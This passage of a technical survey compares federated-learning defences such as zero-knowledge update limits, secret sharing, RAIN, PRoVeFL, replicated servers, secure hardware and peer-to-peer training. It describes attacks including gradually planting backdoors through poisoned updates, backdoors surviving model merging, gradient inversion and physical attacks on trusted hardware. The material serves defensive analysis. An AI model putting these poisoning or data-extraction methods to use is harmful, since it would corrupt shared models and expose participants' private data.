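With a single aggregator, the main compromise is to check each update separately instead of comparing it with the others. Each participant commits to its hidden update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within a published limit. The limit may apply to the update's length or its largest number. If the limit in the example is 1.5, a participant cannot produce a valid proof for 50.

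*RoFL* (2021) measured how much time and data such proofs require for an update with 262,000 numbers. The aggregator needed 19 to 20 seconds per participant to check the proofs and add up the commitments. At that rate, checking 100 participants one after another would take more than half an hour per round. Each participant had to send 75 MB to prove a limit on the update's length, which is 72 times the size of the plain update. Proving a limit on its largest number took 51 MB. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) presents a less demanding method, with a small, bounded risk of letting an oversized update through.

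Participants can also disrupt the masking protocol, for example by sending inconsistent messages. Some systems must then abandon the sum, so one participant can block training. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) presents a protocol that finishes anyway and compares it with earlier ones.

| System | Rounds of messages per sum | If participants disrupt the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | It finishes, but each participant's work grows with the square of their number |
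| RoFL | 6 | It stops |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | It stops |
| ACORN-robust | 6, plus more as participants increase | It finishes |
| Armadillo | 3 | It finishes |

Using fewer rounds saves time because the aggregator has to wait for slow phones in each one. Armadillo ran up to 8.9 times faster than ACORN-robust, although each participant did about 1.6 times as much computation. The tests assumed that at most 5% of participants were malicious and at most 5% dropped out.

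Armadillo guarantees that malicious participants can affect the sum only by lying about their inputs within the limit. But the participant that sent 50 can instead send −1.5 with a valid proof, which lowers the mean of the five updates to 0.5, and it can do this in every round.

A limit on an update's size also doesn't restrict its direction. A backdoored update can be the same size as an honest one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method of scaling an update up to the detector's limit would work here too. The limit stops one participant from replacing the model in a single round, but several participants, or one that returns often, can add the backdoor gradually. The proof doesn't show that the participant trained on real data either, so an update trained on poisoned data can pass.

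The aggregator's operator would usually choose the limit, without being able to see the updates it applies to. A limit that is too low distorts or excludes honest participants with unusual data, and one that is too high does little to stop attacks.

These proofs protect the aggregator from participants but don't protect participants from the aggregator. Armadillo assumes an honest-but-curious aggregator for privacy, and it guarantees a usable sum only if the aggregator follows the protocol. Ma and colleagues add that some earlier systems claimed privacy against a malicious server, but nobody has proved that the claim still holds once the systems check updates. A limit on the size of updates also wouldn't stop a crafted model from exposing participants' data.

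### Merging finished models

Developers also combine models outside federated learning, often by averaging the weights of several finished models that started from the same original. The person who merges them acts as an aggregator for one round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' single-round attack worked almost every time, which suggests that merging is risky too, although they tested it during federated training and not on finished models. Later honest training gradually weakened their backdoor, but a merged model may get no further training, so a backdoor that survives the merge could stay. The attacker would have only one chance to guess how much their model will count in the merge. The person merging the models can also inspect each one, since no secure aggregation hides them, and a model scaled up a hundredfold would be easy to spot.

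## Replacing the single aggregator with several servers, secure hardware or none

Most of the defences so far leave one aggregator in place and limit what it can learn or falsify. Other designs divide its work among several servers, run the aggregator inside protected hardware, or let participants train without a server. Participants must still trust someone, such as two companies that promise not to pool their data, a chip manufacturer, or a group of neighbouring participants.

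### Splitting an update between servers

Suppose participant A wants to contribute the number 7 without showing it to anyone. It picks a random number, 12, and sends that to one server and the difference, 7 − 12 = −5, to a second. This is additive secret sharing, and the two numbers are called shares. Participant B splits 4 into −6 and 10 in the same way.

| Participant | Value | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
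|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 12 | −5 |
| B | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| Sum | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Each server adds up its own column and releases only the total. The totals, 6 and 5, add up to 11, the sum of the values. In practice the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as they do with masks.

With more servers, the participant draws a random number as the share for each server but one, then calculates the last share so that all the shares add up to the value. An attacker with every share can recover the value by adding them, but an attacker missing even one learns nothing about it, however much computing power it has. At least one server must therefore not collude with the others, although participants do not need to know which one.

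In the design by Wei and colleagues, each participant adds noise to its gradient and sends one share to each of several intermediate servers. The servers pass their totals to a parameter server, which updates the model. According to the paper, confidentiality fails if an attacker controls every intermediate server or watches every link that carries shares.

The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because a hospital's shares would normally all leave through the same internet connection, and the design relies on the shares for secrecy, not on encrypted connections. Encrypting each connection would close this gap. Under either condition, the attacker gets the noisy gradient, so the participant's own noise still protects it.

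The parameter server needs a total from every intermediate server, so a single crash stops the round. The design also assumes that all the servers follow the protocol. If server 2 reported 105 instead of 5, the sum would be 111, and nothing in the protocol would reveal the error. The parameter server still sends out the model, so if it deviated from the protocol, it could use gradient suppression to isolate one participant's noisy gradient without obtaining any shares.

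Wei and colleagues tested the system with three intermediate servers on a model with only three parameters, which learned a simple formula from artificial data. Secret sharing tripled how many numbers each participant uploaded and lengthened the average round from 8.4 to 10 seconds. The model explained 97% of the variation in the data when secret sharing was combined with noise, and 94% with the same noise alone. Wei and colleagues present this as an advantage of the combined method. But secret sharing changes the sum only by rounding at the tenth decimal place, so the improvement must have another cause, such as chance.

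### Filtering updates that neither server can read

Secret sharing hides poisoned updates along with honest ones. Two servers can still filter out the poisoned ones, using protocols that multiply and compare shared numbers without revealing them. *RAIN* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that needs relatively few of these operations.

Each participant clips its gradient, adds noise and keeps only the sign of each number. The update becomes a list of plus and minus ones, which prevents an attacker from sending an oversized update. The participant then splits the list into shares for the two servers.

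The servers compare each hidden list with a reference list, which comes from about 100 public examples. They calculate the fraction of signs that differ and subtract it from a threshold. Updates beyond the threshold get no weight, and the remaining weights add up to one. With a reference of (+, +, −, +) and a threshold of 50%, the calculation looks like this:

| Sender | Signs | Fraction that differs | Weight |
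|---|---|---|---|
| Honest participant | (+, +, −, +) | 0% | 0.67 |
| Honest participant | (+, +, −, −) | 25% | 0.33 |
| Attacker | (−, −, +, −) | 100% | 0 |

RAIN reached 87.6% accuracy on handwritten digits with a privacy budget of 10, compared with 80.6% for Camel, an earlier three-server design. Accuracy stayed around 80% even when 90% of the participants were malicious. The threshold depends on the median difference, which no longer reflects honest participants once attackers are the majority, so this resilience must come largely from the reference list. As with FLTrust, whoever chooses the examples has a lot of influence over the model.

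Each participant sent 25 KB per round for the digit model and 76 KB for a model that classifies clothing. The servers took just under a second. The largest reduction in communication per participant in the results is a factor of about 11, compared with an older system called FLGuard, although the abstract claims a factor of up to 90 over earlier work. On clothing images, RAIN needed nearly three times as much communication per participant as Camel.

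RAIN allows one of its two servers to be malicious. If both collude, only the noise participants add to their own updates protects them. They add less noise than they would in a purely local scheme, because the servers are supposed to shuffle the updates so that nobody can link one to its sender.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, both servers generate the order of the shuffle from the same seed, so each can work it out, although the paper states that neither learns it. The servers could not choose different secret orders, because their shares would no longer match. In the first table, if server 1 swapped its two shares and server 2 did not, the pairs would add up to −11 and 22 instead of 7 and 4. The shares still hide the updates. However, the keys for the tags that detect tampering also come from a shared seed, so a malicious server could calculate a valid tag for an altered share. The reported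 detection rate of 100% would not apply to that attack.

### Running existing filters on encrypted updates

*PRoVeFL* can run Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust and several other aggregation rules on encrypted updates. Its servers create a joint encryption key, and each server holds one part of the decryption key. Decryption requires every part, so one honest server can block an improper decryption, but any server can also stop training by refusing to cooperate.

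The servers create a random multiplier, $r$, that none of them knows. Participants multiply their encrypted updates by $r$ and send each server a different section. For trimmed mean, the servers calculate the differences between updates and decrypt the results. If $r$ is 3, the decrypted difference between 1.1 and 50 is 146.7 instead of 48.9. The servers can still tell which value is larger, so they sort the values and drop the extremes. This is much faster than sorting fully encrypted numbers. The servers also check one another's calculations against commitments that the participants publish, and an honest server stops the round if a check fails.

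The cost depends heavily on the rule. The table gives the communication in gigabytes for two servers and a model with 100,000 weights.

| Participants | Limit on length | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

With 200 participants, 500,000 weights and a simple limit on the size of each number, each server needed 3.5 seconds of computation, compared with 31.4 seconds for ELSA, an earlier two-server system. Each participant needed less than a second and sent 20 MB. An image classifier's accuracy stayed around 90% when up to 40% of the participants were malicious, so encryption did not noticeably weaken the filters.

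The privacy guarantee is less convincing. The paper says that updates remain private unless all the servers collude, but its FLTrust procedure reveals the direction of every update. Suppose the reference update is (3, 4), a participant's update is (6, 8), and $r$ is 2. The servers multiply the matching entries and $r$, then decrypt the result, (36, 64). They know the reference, so they can divide by it to get (12, 16), which has the same direction as (6, 8). Gradient inversion with cosine distance uses only the direction. The protocol also adds a random number to each result, but that number has to be too small to change the order of the values, so it hides little.

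The commitments can also reveal the update. For each number $u$ in an update, the participant publishes $g^u$, where $g$ is public, so anyone can guess values of $u$ and check them. Suppose $g$ is 2 and results wrap around at 101. The commitment to 7 is 128 − 101 = 27, and an observer can calculate powers of 2 until 27 appears. Real systems use far larger groups, but an entry between −1 and 1 with four decimal places has only about 20,000 possible values, which is few enough to try them all. The commitments in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* include a random number that keeps $u$ hidden. Doing the same here would fix the weakness, although the servers' checks would have to change too.

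### When two servers are really one

The privacy of all these designs depends on a break-in at one server not making break-ins at the others more likely. Wei and colleagues estimate the risk that an attacker obtains every share as $q^m$, where $m$ is the number of servers and $q$ is the chance of breaking into each one. If $q$ is 10%, the risk with three servers is 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the break-ins are independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single flaw or password opens all the servers. The total risk is then about 1.1%, and increasing the number of servers from three to ten lowers it only to 1%.

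If one operator runs all the servers, a rogue employee or a court order could expose all the shares at once. Li and colleagues give a better example of independence, a cloud provider that works with an outside auditor. But if the auditor rents its server from that provider, the provider physically controls both machines, and someone who takes over its management system might be able to read both sets of shares.

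Servers run by separate organisations in separate data centres may still use the same code. Every participant has to send messages to every server, so a malicious participant could exploit a flaw like the one in FLARE's message handling on all of them. Independently written software would reduce this risk, but it would cost more to develop, and each version would have to follow the protocol exactly.

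Participants also have no technical way to confirm that the servers keep their shares separate, because two servers that secretly pool them can still return the correct sum and leave no trace in the protocol. Contracts and audits can discourage pooling, so the non-collusion condition is more realistic for a hospital network that chooses its own server operators than for phone users who accept a company's choice.

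### Servers that may lie or fail

Replication instead sends every update in full to every server, and each server keeps its own copy of the model, so training can continue when some servers fail or send false results. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) began the study of training in which both servers and participants may be Byzantine.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, describe a system called LiuBei. It needs at least $3f + 1$ servers to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones, so four servers can tolerate one and seven can tolerate two. It also needs at least $2f + 1$ participants for every $f$ that are Byzantine. Training works as follows:

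1. All the machines create the same initial model from a common random seed.
2. Each server collects the participants' gradients, finds the largest group it can assume to be honest whose members lie closest together, and averages that group. With the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 and one assumed attacker, it drops 50 and gets 1.0.
3. Each participant uses its own gradient to predict the next model, then downloads the actual model from one server. It moves to a different server each round.
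4. The participant checks how much its gradient changed relative to the change in weights, and how far the downloaded model is from its prediction. If the model fails either check, it tries another server.
5. At intervals, the servers exchange their models and average the values nearest the median, which keeps the honest copies from drifting apart.

Comparing the models from all the servers would require only $2f + 1$ servers, or three to tolerate one failure, but each participant would have to download several models in every round. LiuBei uses an extra server to avoid most of those downloads. Its first check is fairly strict. With four servers, it accepts values up to the 75th percentile of those seen before, so it would also reject about a quarter of honest models if these values stayed steady.

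Compared with ordinary training in TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library, LiuBei lost about 5% in accuracy and took about 24% longer to converge. The published version of *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2020) reports a convergence overhead of around 32% for its system, ByzSGD. ByzSGD's throughput overhead was 24% to 176% when messages arrived within a known time, and 28% to 220% when they could take arbitrarily long.

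LiuBei assumes that messages arrive within a known time, which is reasonable in a data centre but not for phones. It also assumes that all participants draw their data from the same distribution, which is often untrue of hospitals with different kinds of patients.

Replication also weakens privacy. El Mhamdi and colleagues try to protect the model's accuracy and assume the attacker can already read the gradients. Under their design, an attacker can collect everyone's updates by breaking into just one server. If each of four servers independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker gets the updates is 34%. With secret sharing across the same four servers, it would be 0.01%, because the attacker would have to compromise all four.

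Servers that receive unprotected updates can learn more by working together. Huang (2026), in *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, studies participants who use the same data to train models for several servers. Each model produces a different gradient, and the colluding servers search for one set of images that fits all the gradients. When the models do the same task, the servers average the corrections that each gradient suggests. When the tasks differ, the servers use a bargaining calculation to weight the corrections so that the largest model does not dominate.

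Huang reconstructed images from batches of up to 64, compared with 48 in earlier single-server attacks, without using outside images or a pretrained image generator. Each server received complete gradients, so the attack does not break secret sharing, but it shows that adding servers can increase the risk when participants send them unprotected updates.

### Running the aggregator in protected hardware

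A trusted execution environment keeps the single aggregator but limits its operator's access. It encrypts the program's memory and prevents other software on the machine, including the operating system, from accessing it.

Before it sends an update, a participant can use attestation to check the aggregator in three steps:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed message also contains a public encryption key.
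2. The participant checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program that it, or a reviewer it trusts, has examined.
3. The participant encrypts its update with the public key. Only the isolated program has the private key needed to read it.

Google uses this approach in confidential federated analytics, a system it announced in March 2025. The system finds new words that many Gboard users type. Each phone encrypts its data and specifies which programs may process it. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. The approved program adds noise before it releases results, and Google publishes the code so that outsiders can inspect it. Phones therefore get the proof about the server that Google's 2019 system did not offer. The system counts words and does not train a model, so the operator has no weights to alter.

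In training, attestation covers the program but not necessarily the weights it loads. If the approved program accepts whatever weights the operator supplies, it will send out a crafted model and return a correct sum that exposes someone's data. To prevent this, the program would have to create the first model itself, start each round from the previous result, and release only sums with enough noise. Attestation also does not catch bugs such as FLARE's message-handling flaw.

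Attackers can also defeat secure hardware. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected environments from Intel and AMD: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value, which lets the attacker recognise patterns or replay old data. The equipment cost about $1,000 or less.

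WireTap and TEE.fail also extracted keys used to sign attestations. With such a key, an operator could run any program on an ordinary machine and convince participants that it was the approved program in protected hardware. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against physical attacks of this kind, but an aggregator's operator may own the machine and have all the physical access it needs. Renting the machine from a cloud provider would make a physical attack harder for the operator, but participants would then have to trust the provider.

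Other attacks need no physical access. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, lets someone who controls the host's software interfere with a protected virtual machine on AMD processors. AMD issued updates for it. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws, but participants must then check that the aggregator has installed the fix as well as the approved program.

### Training without an aggregator

In peer-to-peer training, each participant trains its own copy of the model on its own data, exchanges models with some or all of the others, and averages the models it receives with its own. No single party can stop the training or falsify everyone's result.

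But the neighbours gain some of the aggregator's powers. Each receives another participant's individual model, as an aggregator does without secure aggregation, and can try to reconstruct the data it was trained on. A neighbour can also manipulate the model, as a malicious participant can under plain averaging, and a participant with few neighbours has fewer models from honest neighbours to offset the harm.

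Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso argued in 2022 that peer-to-peer training is no more secure than federated learning and exposes participants to more attackers. They found that any participant could carry out attacks such as gradient inversion and even take full control of an honest participant's model. In their analysis, protecting privacy with the available methods required every participant to connect to every other one, which removes the practical benefit of having no server.

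Ji and colleagues disputed this in 2024. They measured how much information each arrangement leaks and concluded that peer-to-peer training generally protects privacy better when participants have no fully trusted server. They attributed the earlier result to its assumptions about how participants connect and which attacks they face. The two positions are partly compatible, because peer-to-peer training can reduce how much any one attacker sees while increasing the number of participants able to attack.

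Cryptography can also hide the individual models. According to *PRoVeFL*, a serverless design by Franzese and colleagues protects updates, filters out harmful ones and checks the results, even if participants are malicious. But the paper describes this design as hard to deploy in large federations, because the participants have to do all the cryptographic work among themselves.

Other research focuses on how peers can agree when some of them lie. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020) adapts the averaging rule that LiuBei uses. It also suggests a faster version, in which each honest peer drops the gradients that differ most from its own. This version works only if the peer can rely on its own data, so it may suit a hospital with typical patients better than one with unusual ones.

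The same paper proves a limit for networks where messages can take arbitrarily long. Suppose there are $h$ honest peers and $f$ Byzantine ones, and each peer waits for $q$ messages. No algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than

$$\frac{h + 2f - q}{h}$$

times the largest distance between the honest peers' inputs. If 10 of 100 peers are Byzantine, the others cannot safely wait for more than 90 messages, which gives a minimum of 22%.

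*Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (2026) compares how many dishonest (Byzantine) peers different methods tolerate. When messages arrive on time, the averaging rule needs more than four times as many peers in total as dishonest ones, and each exchange shrinks the distance between honest peers to at most two thirds of its previous value. With unlimited delays, it needs more than seven times as many, and each exchange shrinks the distance only to at most four fifths. After ten exchanges, the remaining distance is at most 2% of the original in the first case and 11% in the second. The paper's own method needs just over four times as many peers as dishonest ones even with unlimited delays, so a group of five can tolerate one dishonest peer, while the averaging rule needs a group of eight.

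These guarantees cover agreement on a model, not privacy. They also assume that each peer is a real, separate participant, so an attacker who can create Sybil participants can exceed any of the limits. Hospitals can prevent this by admitting only members they know. Peer-to-peer training is much less practical for phones, which depend on a server to reach one another.

### What each design protects, trusts and costs

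| Design | What it protects | What participants must trust | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing, as in Wei and colleagues | Individual updates | At least one server keeps its shares private, and all servers follow the protocol | One upload per server, and any server failure stops the round |
| RAIN | Updates, and the model against poisoning | The two servers do not collude, and the public examples are representative | Noise lowers accuracy, and the shuffle and tags have flaws |
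| *PRoVeFL* | The filtering and the result, and updates in principle | At least one honest server | Up to 26 GB for Krum with 200 participants, and the published protocol leaks information about updates |
| Replicated servers, as in LiuBei | The model and continued training | Fewer than a third of servers are Byzantine, and none misuses the updates it reads | About 24% slower convergence and 5% lower accuracy |
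| Trusted execution environment | Updates and the calculation | The chip manufacturer, the approved program and whoever has physical access | Special hardware, code reviews and prompt security updates |
| Peer-to-peer training | Continued training without a central server | Neighbours that receive models, and enough honest peers | More connections, and more parties able to attack |
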